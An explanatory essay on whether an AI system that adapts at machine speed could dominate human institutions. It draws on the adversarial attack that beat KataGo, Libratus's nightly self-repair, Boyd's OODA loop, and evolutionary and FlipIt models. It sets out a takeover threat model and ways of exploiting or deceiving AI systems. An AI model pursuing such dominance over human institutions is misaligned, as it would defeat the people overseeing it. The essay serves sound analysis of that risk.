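# Speed of adaptation in open-ended conflict between AI and human institutions

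## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Speed of adaptation is how quickly one side in a conflict changes its strategy in response to the other. It matters most in open-ended conflict, which has no fixed list of moves and no known solution, and where either side can invent something the other has never seen. Examples include war, computer security and fraud. An AI system might revise its strategy overnight and pass the revision to every copy of itself, while a government, an army or a large company may need months to do the same.

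Some people conclude from this difference in speed that an AI system adapting at machine speed would dominate human institutions, because it would counter each new move against it before people could share that move with others. This conclusion depends on relative speed. Humans could keep finding moves that work and still lose if none worked for long.

### Strategy cycles

In a strategy cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no single strategy is best. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. A player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices and plays the counter-strategy, paper, which scissors beats in turn.

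*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition of a cycle. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, f(a, b) is the payoff to strategy a against strategy b, and a beats b when f(a, b) > 0. A list of strategies forms a cycle when each one beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Most of those strategies are weak, however, and the paper hypothesizes that cycles thin out as skill rises, until at the top the better player wins regardless of style. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies in real-world chess and found the same pattern. If this pattern held in every game, a strong enough player would be at little risk from counter-strategies.

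The statement that every strategy has a counter also has an exception. In rock-paper-scissors, picking each move at random a third of the time has no counter. When both players do this, the game is in Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But calculating an equilibrium mixture requires a list of the possible moves and the payoff for every pair of moves, and open-ended conflict has no such list. Even when the list is short, people do not reliably settle on the equilibrium mixture. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2019) reviews work on repeated play in which groups of players cycle collectively through the three moves.

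### Fixed and adaptive players

A fixed system is a player that does not change how it acts in response to its opponents. Even a very strong fixed system is vulnerable if a counter exists, someone finds it, and the finder can teach it to others, because the system will not adapt to stop the counter from working again.

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, was such a player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The second program learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimated that KataGo was much stronger than the best humans. Yet the second program loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This is a rock-paper-scissors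 cycle at a level of skill where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few such cycles.

The trick then spread. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Kellin Pelrine as one of the researchers and an amateur player. He learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used it against several other strong Go programs. KataGo's developers changed its training in December 2022, with partial success, but losing games did not by itself change the program.

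A counter may exist long before anyone finds it. KataGo appeared in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick in more than three years of public play. Their search for it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A newer agent for the online strategy game Generals.io has fared better so far. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment and won 82.5% of 1,147 games. Ten weeks is a short trial, but a fixed system can evidently hold its place for a while against people free to look for its weaknesses.

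The poker program Libratus was an adaptive player. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four leading professionals, who pooled what they had noticed each evening. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that each night a separate algorithm identified the holes in Libratus's strategy that the professionals had exploited, ranked them and patched the top three. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, told the university during the match that whenever they found a weakness, "the weakness disappears the next day". Aupperlee's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* quotes another, Dong Kim, who said in an interview afterwards that they had been "one step behind Libratus every day". Libratus finished about 1.77 million chips ahead.

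The match is probably the clearest small example of the claim, but it should be read with caution. Kim added that some of the holes had never existed, and Libratus sometimes needed more than a night to repair large ones. Nobody ran the same match with the repairs switched off, and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, also credited its analysis of the closing stages of each hand as a major advantage. Libratus was also unusual in adapting by repairing its own play. Programs of this sort typically look for the opponent's mistakes and exploit them, and *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) explains that this leaves them open to an opponent who shifts strategy.

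### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning from speed to dominance runs as follows.

1. The conflict has no solution that either side can compute.
2. Each strategy therefore has a counter, including whatever the AI system is doing now.
3. A counter does lasting harm only if it spreads before the AI system answers it.
4. The AI system can answer a counter sooner than humans can spread it.
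5. Humans therefore cannot accumulate working counters.
6. The AI system therefore prevails.

The premise is that neither side can compute a solution. In a game such as Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, this is a matter of mathematics. In war or politics it is close to true by definition, because nobody can write down all the moves. It does not quite follow that every strategy has a counter, since a player might find an excellent strategy without being able to prove that it is excellent. The useful evidence on whether a strategy has a counter comes from determined searches for weaknesses, like the one against KataGo. In practice, a counter matters only if people can find it while the conflict lasts.

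The premise that only widespread counters do lasting harm assumes that a single use can do only limited damage. That is true in poker, where one clever hand wins only one pot, but not when a saboteur needs to cut a power supply only once. Records of past conflicts can show how much of the damage came from first uses and how much from later imitation.

Whether an AI system can counter a new human tactic before people spread it to one another is an empirical question. The relevant evidence is response times in wartime countermeasures, software patching and experiments in which both sides adapt. The poker program Libratus met this condition by a modest margin. Its four opponents, staying in one hotel, could share a discovery in an evening, and the repair was usually ready by morning.

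The step about accumulation has some formal support. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who can learn whether a strategy works only by using it, against an opponent who learns from each use. Suppose the player wants a strategy that wins with probability at least q and tolerates an error rate of ε. One candidate starts with a winning probability of q + Δ, which falls by at most λ per game as the opponent learns, so its advantage lasts at least Δ/λ games. Lyu and Xu prove that a reliable choice against the worst such opponent requires Δ/λ to be at least of the order of q(1 − q)/(εΔ²). With a target of 60%, a starting margin of ten percentage points and a 5% error rate, that is roughly 480 games, up to a constant factor. If the opponent can remove the margin in fewer games, the player cannot both reliably avoid recommending a strategy that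 has fallen below the target and be likely to find one that still meets it.

They also tested the idea on rock-paper-scissors, starting from the records of 21 people who had each played 300 rounds against a bot. The bot tallies three habits and plays against the most frequent one. After rock, for example, a player may stay with rock, go on to paper (which beats rock) or drop back to scissors (which rock beats). The researchers' procedure tried out the three habits and had to recommend one that would still win at least 55% of the time in the next round. It succeeded in 8.81% of replays when it had 80 rounds, but in only 1.55% when it had 200. With more rounds, the trials were longer, and the bot learned more from them than the procedure did.

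Lyu and Xu's model supports the idea that a counter becomes less effective with use, but it does not show that humans can never have several effective counters at once. Humans might test counters where the opponent cannot watch, hold them back, and release them together, which the player in the model cannot do.

The last step, from "humans cannot accumulate counters" to "the AI system prevails", needs evidence about how whole conflicts ended and what each side had when they began.

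### Response time and its parts

Much of this depends on response time, which is the time from an opponent's new move until an effective answer is in use across one's own side. The side must detect that something has changed, understand what it is, decide on an answer, produce it, and distribute it to everyone who needs it. The first four steps resemble the decision cycles of military theory, the best known of which is American colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Distribution is easy to forget, and for a large organisation it may take the longest.

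*Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes an example from software. A group of AI research agents had built a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online card game, and a new version won first place in 24.2% of simulated tests, compared with 12.8% for its predecessor. Against real opponents, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. The agents' process quickly detected the drop and paused live play. Explaining the drop was harder because two causes overlapped: faults in the game client, which affected 18 of the 32 games, and a weakness in the early and middle game that the agents' own simulation had hidden. After identifying both, the process retrained the player and put a new version into live games, where the rating climbed again.

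When each part has to wait for the one before, response time is a sum:

R = t(detect) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(distribute)

An imaginary agency takes 2 days to notice a new form of fraud, 5 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do, 3 to write new instructions and 40 to train its branches, for a total of 60 days. A machine that made the decision instantly would cut the total to 50. Software has its largest natural advantage in the last step, spreading the change. The poker program Libratus played eight hands at a time, two against each professional, so one overnight fix applied to every game at once. Human organisations are slower for reasons that intelligence does not remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that human thought, learning and interaction are hard to speed up and that many institutions run on rigid schedules.

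Fast action, fast thought and fast adaptation are easy to confuse. Fast action is a short delay between a situation and a move. Fast thought is a large amount of reasoning in a given time. Fast adaptation is a short response time in the sense just defined, and a system can have either of the others without it. The poker bot in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) never took more than five seconds over a decision, and it saved time by reusing stored solutions. This let it act fast, but stored solutions don't help with anything new. Extra thought can also do little on its own. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to the ring trick when it was allowed to examine ten million positions per move. Libratus adapted fast without acting fast. It moved at what New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players* calls a deliberate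 pace, but it had changed by the next morning.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that speed wins may mean any of three things.

**Speed helps.** Other things equal, a side does better with a shorter response time than with a longer one. This is the modest claim, and the poker match is consistent with it.

**Speed ends the cycle.** The faster side reaches a point where new counters stop mattering, either because none remain to be found or because each one is blocked before it brings any gain. This is a much stronger claim than saying the faster side stays ahead, since a side can be one step ahead every day while the cycle continues forever. Libratus could converge because two-player poker has an equilibrium, and each repair could bring the program's play closer to it. In an open-ended conflict, a repair may just create a different weakness.

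The claim that **speed decides the conflict** means that the faster side wins overall. That side could fail to win even after shutting off every countermeasure, if the slower side controls more resources or needs only to survive. It could also win while the two sides are still countering each other, by using a brief lead to gain a decisive advantage, meaning one that the other side can no longer reverse.

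### Where institutions differ from opponents at a board

Nearly all the examples so far come from games, which leave out much of what institutions can do. A Go player cannot change the rules halfway through. An earlier trick against KataGo induced it to pass too soon, and depended on the particular scoring rules KataGo had been set to use. A legislature or bank harmed by such a loophole can abolish the rule. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that the more an AI system profits from other people's habits, the more reason it gives them to change strategy, look for alternatives or leave the interaction.

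Institutions can also invent moves. Lyu and Xu studied a rock-paper-scissors player choosing among three habits, and they note that the search becomes more open-ended once a player can develop new strategies in response to earlier games. If inventing moves is slow and spreading them is quick, then who spreads or answers moves first is the wrong thing to compare.

Losses can also be permanent. KataGo could start a new game after every loss, and the poker professionals came back each morning to try something else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid technological change will bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error as they usually do. A government that loses control of something vital may not get a second attempt. The same holds for the AI system, which can't use what it learns from a defeat if its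 operators have shut it down.

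## The decision cycle in military theory

The best-known theory of why the faster side wins comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975. Boyd published almost nothing and presented his ideas in briefings, chiefly "Patterns of Conflict", which he first gave in 1976 and revised for a decade. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) reproduces the August 1987 version of the slides, one of 19 versions that the book's editor, Grant Hammond, has seen.

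### From dogfights to a general theory

Boyd started from fighter aircraft. A pilot who can switch from one manoeuvre to another faster than his pursuer, losing speed and regaining it while turning tightly, can make the pursuer overshoot. Boyd called such a switch a fast transient and built *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (Boyd, 1976), a briefing that grew out of a small NASA contract, around it. One chart dealt with short-range air combat. *Fast transients?* (Slightly East of New, 2010) points out that on the next chart Boyd extended the idea to war in general, claiming that a side that operated "inside our adversaries' time scales" would cause confusion and disorder among them. Flight performance supported the claim about air combat, but the broader claim was about minds and organisations and needed separate evidence.

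In "Patterns of Conflict" Boyd divided the opponent's time scale into observation, orientation, decision and action, the four parts of the OODA loop. For example, a commander defending a river gets a report from her scouts that tanks are near the northern bridge (observation). She interprets the report using her training and what she knows of the enemy, and concludes that the main attack will come in the north (orientation). She chooses to send her reserve there (decision), and the reserve moves (action). The move changes the situation, the scouts report how the enemy responded, and the cycle begins again.

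Now suppose she needs ten hours after the scouts' report to get the reserve into place, and the enemy can shift its attack every four hours. By the time the reserve reaches the northern bridge, the enemy has shifted twice, and her order no longer fits the situation. So far the theory is only a claim about delay. The military historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's.

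Boyd went further and claimed that the errors compound. The commander's next reports don't match her picture of the battle, so she takes longer to interpret them. If that adds two hours to her cycle, the enemy can shift a third time. She begins to overreact to feints and underreact to real attacks. Officers who marched to the wrong bridge lose faith in her orders, and units start to act on different ideas of what is happening. Boyd describes the end of the process as paralysis and the collapse of the will to resist. An army could reach that state with most of its soldiers and weapons intact, which made the theory attractive to officers who expected to fight a larger enemy.

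In Boyd's account, the slower side may still have good countermeasures, but it loses because it can no longer work out which one fits or get all its parts to use the same one. This differs from winning by blocking each countermeasure before it spreads.

Boyd wanted a side to shorten its own decision cycle and lengthen its opponent's, so hiding, lying and jamming were as important as speed. For a fighter pilot, this meant having quick sensors and fast-firing weapons, but also an aircraft that was hard to detect. He added that a side should act less predictably than its opponent, since an opponent can learn a fast but regular rhythm.

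### Into Marine Corps doctrine

Boyd's ideas reached the US Marine Corps through its schools. In January 1980 he gave "Patterns of Conflict" at the Amphibious Warfare School, and he and an instructor there, Michael Wyly, then changed the curriculum. Hammond credits Boyd, Wyly and General Al Gray with much of the Corps's move to manoeuvre warfare, which aims to break up an enemy force by attacking its weak points instead of wearing it down with firepower. John Schmitt, guided by Gray and working with Boyd, wrote *Warfighting* (1989), the manual that made manoeuvre warfare official doctrine. The manual keeps Boyd's claim about speed almost unchanged: the side that consistently decides and acts faster gains a great and often decisive advantage.

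The doctrine seeks this speed mainly by changing who decides. Boyd wanted senior commanders to set the aims and allocate resources, and junior ones to choose how to act. A platoon leader who knows what the commander is trying to achieve can then seize an opening without reporting it up the chain and waiting for an order. The organisation then spends much less time making and distributing decisions. However, this arrangement can take years to prepare. Hammond describes a force that has trained and rehearsed together until its members understand their commander's intent and trust one another's judgement.

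*Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* opens by quoting General Charles Krulak, a later head of the Marine Corps, who described Boyd's lesson as "compressing time, using time as an ally". After the 1991 Gulf War, Krulak called Boyd an architect of the victory and wrote that the Iraqi army had collapsed morally and intellectually. Commanders and television presenters also said the coalition won because it had got inside the enemy's decision cycle. But the coalition also controlled the air and had much better equipment, so the war is weak evidence about the effect of decision speed alone.

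### The evidence from Korea

The most persuasive example came from the Korean War of 1950–53, in which American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The US Air Force reported that it had destroyed ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, and in 1977 Boyd put the figure at about eleven. He found this puzzling because the MiG could climb and accelerate better, and the two aircraft seemed roughly equal overall. American pilots had more training and experience, but he did not think this could explain so large a gap.

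His explanation was the decision cycle. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a clearer view, which helped him observe and orient. Its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvre with little effort, so he could act on a decision sooner. On this account, the MiG pilot fell further behind with each cycle until he lost track of the fight.

Robinson, an Australian army reservist and military historian who had accepted the 10:1 figure in a 2021 book, later re-examined the evidence. He collected estimates by Walter Kross, a US Air Force officer, and the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy, Warren Thompson and Thomas Cleaver.

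| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed per F-86 lost |
|---|---|
| US Far East Air Forces, final report on the war | 10 |
| Kross (1985) | 4.9 up to December 1952, 20 in the last six months |
| Werrell (2005) | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson (2012) | 5.8 overall; 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions, 9.1 against all other units |
| Cleaver (2019) | between 1.1 and 1.5 |

The spread comes largely from how each side counted. The US Air Force attributed only 110 of its 224 lost Sabres to enemy action, and, according to Cleaver, it did not count aircraft that got back to base as combat losses, even if they never flew again. By 1952 it also accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill when nobody had seen the MiG go down. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* puts the kill ratio at about 8:1, close to Werrell's number. Robinson regards the original ratio as wartime propaganda and thinks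 the Sabres came out only slightly ahead.

Whatever advantage remained also has other explanations. The museum credits better-trained pilots. Taylor, in *MIG Operations in Korea*, a report for the US Air War College, accepted the 10:1 ratio but attributed it to earlier combat experience and a good gunsight, among other things. A design fault sent some MiGs into a spin at very high speed, and Sabre pilots may have claimed them as kills. Between January and August 1952, two inexperienced Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses while taking off or landing, when Sabres were waiting over their airfields. In the last months of the war the Sabres had become more numerous, and the remaining Soviet pilots avoided combat because nobody wanted to be the last to die. Boyd arrived only in March 1953, when the war was at its most one-sided, and Hankins (2018) notes that he never fired his gun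 in combat.

Dildy and Thompson's figures show that American pilots did more than six times better against ordinary units than against the elite Soviet divisions. The pilots had the canopy and the hydraulic controls against every opponent, so the design of the aircraft cannot explain the difference. The likely explanation is the skill of the opposing pilots. A defender of Boyd could answer that skill is also a matter of the decision cycle, because an experienced pilot interprets what he sees sooner. A defender who says this keeps the theory but gives up the specific claim about canopies and controls that made Korea look like evidence for it.

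When an instructor at the US Army's staff college questioned the Korean data in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the idea had come from flight tests of two later prototypes, the YF-16 and YF-17. The revised ratio therefore may not affect the account of the theory's origin, but it does remove the example that the theory's supporters cited most.

Kill counts also leave out each side's aims. The MiGs were there to stop bombers, and they disrupted American bombing even while losing to Sabres. China got much of what it wanted from the war, even though its pilots often lost in the air. It rotated its units through the fighting so that as many pilots as possible gained experience, and within four years of 1949 it had turned a small force of trainees into a large jet air force.

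### Quickness and orientation

One objection to the theory is that a decision can be fast and still be bad. Boyd's associates agree, and say he never meant otherwise. INFORMS (2010), discussing the loop for operations research specialists, says it over-simplifies Boyd's work to claim that the shorter loop always wins.

In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chuck Spinney, who worked closely with Boyd, describes two opponents, A and B, of whom B normally has the faster cycle. A spends months persuading B that an attack will come at one place, and can check whether B believes it. A then attacks somewhere else. B responds at once but in the wrong direction, so its speed takes it further from where it needs to be. Spinney calls A the quicker of the two because A controls the pace and shape of events.

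His historical parallel is the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton and faked its radio traffic to suggest a landing at the Pas de Calais. Because they had broken German codes, they could see that the deception was working and adjust the false information they supplied. Hitler and his high command held back armoured reserves long enough for the Allies to secure a beachhead, although German units on the ground reacted faster than Allied ones. Six months later the Germans surprised the Allies with the Ardennes offensive, which they had planned over secure telephone lines that the Allies could not intercept.

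Boyd's last work supports this reading. As late as 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing a simple sequence of four steps. For his final briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", he needed a drawing of the loop and found a circle inadequate. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, says that Boyd had used the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five of his 319 earlier slides and had defined it on none of them.

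The finished diagram, which appears in corrected form in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, still has a main path from observation to action. Boyd labelled the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, with feedback to observation. Orientation is the most detailed step, with five connected parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience, new information, and taking ideas apart and recombining them. Two more arrows run from orientation without passing through decision, and Boyd called these implicit guidance and control. One goes to action and covers what a trained person does without stopping to choose, as when a driver brakes for a child. The other goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects what they notice. An error in orientation therefore distorts the evidence that might have corrected it, and speeding up the other steps does not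 help.

This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test. An observer can measure speed with a clock, but quickness in Spinney's sense is close to having the initiative, and it is hard to tell who has the initiative until the fighting is over. If the winner always turns out to have been the quicker side, the theory no longer predicts anything. Spinney partly guards against this by naming a condition that investigators can check separately. The condition is that A could see into B's picture of events while B could not see into A's. He also warns against generalising from his example, which he deliberately made extreme.

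### Timing, scale and testing

Waiting can also work better than acting quickly. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot of the Second World War and the highest-scoring fighter ace in history, learned his method from an older comrade named Rossmann. Pilots usually attacked an enemy aircraft on sight. From Balloons to Drones' *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* describes how Rossmann instead studied the situation first and attacked only if he thought he could achieve surprise. Hartmann believed that without this method he would have been "just another dogfighter". The advantage came from choosing when to attack, because a pilot who never saw his attacker could not respond, however quickly he made decisions.

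Hammond explains that by rapidity Boyd meant control of tempo, which includes knowing when to slow down. Much of the evidence for manoeuvre warfare fits that description better than it fits fast reaction. Boyd counted the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in August 1945 among the best executed manoeuvre campaigns. The battle lasted 11 days, but the Soviet command had spent three months moving forces some 6,000 miles while the Japanese expected no attack before the following spring. The Soviet side was also much stronger, with over 5,000 tanks, so we cannot tell from this campaign how much the surprise helped.

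Other critics doubt that what is true of two pilots, who each observe, decide and act alone, also holds for two armies. One critic, quoted in Frans Osinga's study of Boyd, calculated that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, a loop of at least 36 hours. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. The critic explains this by arguing that forces observe, orient and act continuously but make decisions only occasionally, so there is no loop for an enemy to get inside.

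Boyd's late diagram partly answers this objection, since its feedback paths and implicit guidance already allow several things to happen at once. But a process in which everything overlaps has no single length, so it is unclear what getting inside it means. Spinney replies that an organisation has loops at several levels. In Normandy, he argues, the Allies were slower than the Germans in local fighting but ahead of them in the campaign as a whole. This is plausible, and it means that a comparison of speeds must specify the level. A side that answers every tactic within minutes may still take years to see that its strategy is wrong. Spinney thinks guerrillas have often benefited from this, because their ties to local people let them understand a war better than a faster army does.

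The theory is also hard to test. Michael Hankins, the historian who corrected Robinson on the Korean figures, complains in *Flying Camelot* (2021) that the loop is vague enough for supporters and critics to find what they want in it. Defenders usually reply that it is useful. Many fighter pilots still work with it, and Hammond insists that Boyd meant his briefings as conversations with an audience, never as doctrine. That is a fair defence of a teaching aid, but the prediction that faster adaptation beats a capable opponent needs a stricter test. Someone would have to measure how long each side takes to produce an effective answer, before the result is known, and compare sides of similar strength. None of Boyd's historical cases comes close to meeting that standard.

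### Automating the loop

Software can do parts of the loop, such as scanning sensor data, comparing options and sending out orders, in seconds, far faster than people can. Anyone who accepts the short form of the doctrine, that the side that decides faster gains an often decisive advantage, has a reason to automate as much as possible. That reason grows stronger once the opponent automates, because a ten-minute human approval then puts its side ten minutes behind on every cycle.

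Spinney's example suggests the opposite conclusion. A targeting system that observes, decides and acts within seconds, but relies on an interpretation of the enemy that its builders fixed months earlier, is like the speedy B. Spinney thought in 2015 that something like this was already happening in American drone warfare, where the orientation behind the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, was distorting what the people in the chain observed. Automation could make this worse by removing the pauses in which somebody might notice that the reports no longer fit the interpretation. The Go program KataGo had the same problem on a small scale, since extra calculation didn't change its training and so didn't fix its weakness to the ring trick.

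This warning applies in full if the software speeds up observation, decision and action while orientation stays fixed. But software can also revise its own orientation, as the poker program Libratus did when it repaired its strategy each night. An AI system that retrains between encounters can still reorient, and may do so sooner than a general staff would.

Such a system has its own weakness, because it learns from what its opponent lets it see. If the German high command had retrained a model every night on the Allies' false radio traffic, the model might well have grown more confident each time that the invasion would come at Calais. Frequent updating helps a deceiver who controls the data. However, the Allies could keep adjusting their deception only because they were reading German messages, and people trying to mislead an AI system would need a comparable way to monitor its current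 predictions.

The collapse that Boyd described may threaten human institutions more than AI systems. It works through fear and mistrust, which have no obvious equivalent in a set of identical programs, although conflicting data could still make the copies work at cross purposes. A human institution facing a faster AI system thus risks falling apart as well as acting too late. On Boyd's account, its best protection is to let people who share an aim and trust one another act without waiting for orders, as the Marines chose to do. The AI side's advantage is likely to be largest where the action is itself digital, since deciding in seconds does not make a tank brigade travel faster.

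## How much the faster side gains when no strategy is best

Boyd's theory doesn't specify how much a given lead in speed is worth. Simple mathematical models can quantify this for contests in which every strategy has a counter. The results depend heavily on whether the slower side commits to one strategy at a time and whether one side's gain is the other's loss.

### A share of the time

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. As an illustration, suppose that each side keeps showing the same face until it has noticed that it is losing and prepared an answer, which takes A an average of a days and B an average of b days. Once A falls behind, it stays behind for a days and then switches. Now B is behind, and stays there for b days. A is therefore ahead for this share of the time:

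b / (a + b)

If A needs 1 day and B needs 30, A is ahead for 30 days out of every 31, or about 97% of the time.

Each side's share depends only on the ratio of the two response times. If A responds r times as fast as B, A's share is r/(1 + r), which is 50% at equal speed, 91% with a tenfold lead and 99.7% with a 300-fold lead. A side that is already thirty times as fast therefore gains little from more speed, while the slower side can gain much more. If A responds in one day and B cuts its response time from 30 days to 3, B's share rises from 3% to 25%.

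The cycle never ends in this example. B finds a working counter as often as A does, about 12 times a year. A's speed shortens how long each of B's counters works, but it does not reduce their number.

Time spent ahead is also an incomplete measure of success. If A loses thirty times as much in a day behind as it gains in a day ahead, the two sides end up even at these speeds. Whether being ahead for a large share of the time leads to victory depends on what a side can do while it is ahead.

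### Where the speed comes from

In the illustration, a whole side switches at once. In a species or a large organisation, a new behaviour starts with a few members and has to spread to the rest, so several factors can make one side faster. Biologists have studied these factors because parasites and their hosts are in much the same position as the two players. They call the faster-evolving side's advantage the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The name goes back to Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises as the idea that species must keep evolving to survive their enemies but on average get no fitter.

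In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) asked which sources of evolutionary speed produce the effect. They modelled two populations of fixed size playing a version of matching pennies, in which the winner of each encounter gets 1 and the loser 0. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the same population. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and an offspring occasionally mutates to the other strategy. Researchers also use this process to model people copying one another, so the results are relevant outside biology.

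A population in this model can evolve faster through shorter generations, more frequent mutations, larger numbers or stronger selection. Under stronger selection, a given difference in payoff has more effect on who reproduces. Veller and colleagues gave the two populations a tenfold difference in one of these factors at a time and looked at which population was ahead after 50 generations and after 50,000.

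| Source of speed | Rough equivalent in an organisation | Effect after 50 generations | Effect in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | More frequent chances to revise practice | Helps a little | Helps |
| More mutation | More experiments with new practices | None | Helps |
| Stronger selection | Closer attention to what works | Helps a lot | Helps |
| Larger population | More units trying things | Helps a lot | Helps |

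Faster evolution of any kind is an advantage in the long run. In the short run, every source of speed helps except faster mutation. Over 50 generations, selection acts mostly on variants the populations already have, so producing new ones faster makes no visible difference. The paper's closing discussion overstates these results by saying that every source of speed helps in both periods. On this model, an organisation in a short conflict would do better to copy its existing good answers quickly than to generate more new ones.

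The benefit of stronger selection fits an old observation in biology that the side with more at stake adapts faster. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. The same effect could help a human institution fighting for its survival against an opponent for whom the contest is minor.

Veller and colleagues also derived exact long-run results for the case where mutations are rare. Suppose that the populations are equal in size (N) and strength of selection (w), and that new variants arise r times as often in the first as in the second. Let K = (1 + w)^(N − 1), which is how many times likelier a helpful variant is to take over a population than a harmful one. Rearranging their formula gives the share of time for which the first population is ahead:

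(1 + Kr) / ((1 + K)(1 + r))

When selection is strong, K is very large and the share becomes r/(1 + r), the same as in the illustration. When selection is weaker, speed helps less. With 50 individuals and w = 0.05, K is about 11, and a tenfold lead in speed gives a share of 84% instead of 91%. No lead in speed gets the faster population above 92%, because it produces harmful changes as fast as helpful ones, and some of the harmful ones spread by chance. For an AI system that retrains constantly, the equivalent would be an update that breaks something that was working. Such a system gains most from its speed if it can tell good changes from bad ones.

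The model keeps both populations at a fixed size, however badly either is losing. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, let the sizes rise and fall with success and found that the cycles soon collapsed. Chance matters more in a small population, so one variant quickly took over and the others disappeared. A side left with one variant has lost the strategies it would need to respond to its opponent's next change. The time-share formula therefore applies only while both sides keep a range of strategies.

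It also applies only to cycles. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* distinguishes cycling, where rare types do well because the enemy has not adapted to them, from arms races, where each new type replaces the last and both sides keep improving. If a conflict is an arms race, the faster side's lead in quality may grow over time, which is a larger gain than a fixed share of the days.

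### When moves cost something

The discussion so far has ignored the money, staff time or computing power that each change of strategy uses in practice. A side can choose how often to make such changes, and *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender who both want control of something such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, as when an attacker steals a password and the defender resets it. Neither can see that the other has moved until they make a move themselves.

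In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time. The faster player makes f moves a day and the slower one makes s. The chance that the slower player moves within any one of the faster player's intervals is s/f. When this happens, the slower player holds the resource for half the interval on average. The slower player thus holds it s/(2f) of the time, and the faster player 1 − s/(2f). With a tenfold difference in speed, the faster player holds it 95% of the time. The earlier formula gives 91%, because there each player waits out a full response time after each loss instead of moving on a schedule.

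To include costs, measure the price of a move by the days of control it is worth, k_f for the faster player and k_s for the slower. The net benefits are then:

- faster player: 1 − s/(2f) − k_f·f
- slower player: s/(2f) − k_s·s = s·(1/(2f) − k_s)

The slower player's benefit is s times the bracket, so its best choice depends on the bracket's sign. If f is below 1/(2k_s), moving more often increases the benefit. If f is above 1/(2k_s), moving at any rate gives a negative benefit, and the slower player does best to quit. An equilibrium therefore requires f = 1/(2k_s). The faster player must also have no reason to change speed. Setting the derivative of the first expression to zero gives s = 2k_f·f², which equals k_f/(2k_s²) at that value of f. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that these are the equilibrium rates when k_f is less than k_s.

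Suppose each move by the faster side uses up the value of 1 day of control, and each move by the slower side uses up the value of 10. The faster side moves every 20 days and the slower side every 200. The faster side holds the resource 95% of the time and uses 5% of the resource's value on moves, for a net gain of 90%. The slower side holds it 5% of the time and uses all of that value on moves, so it gains nothing and would do just as well to give up. If the faster side moved more often than every 20 days, the slower side would lose by staying, since each of its moves would gain fewer than 10 days of control on average. When moves use up the same value for both sides, each side holds the resource half the time and their moves together use up its full value.

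The tenfold difference in speed here comes from a tenfold difference in cost. An AI system that could act every minute would still hold back if each useful action were expensive. Copying a software update to a thousand machines costs very little, but finding the update may cost much more, as the long computer search for a weakness in KataGo showed. FlipIt leaves out the cost and difficulty of inventing new moves, because the same move always works.

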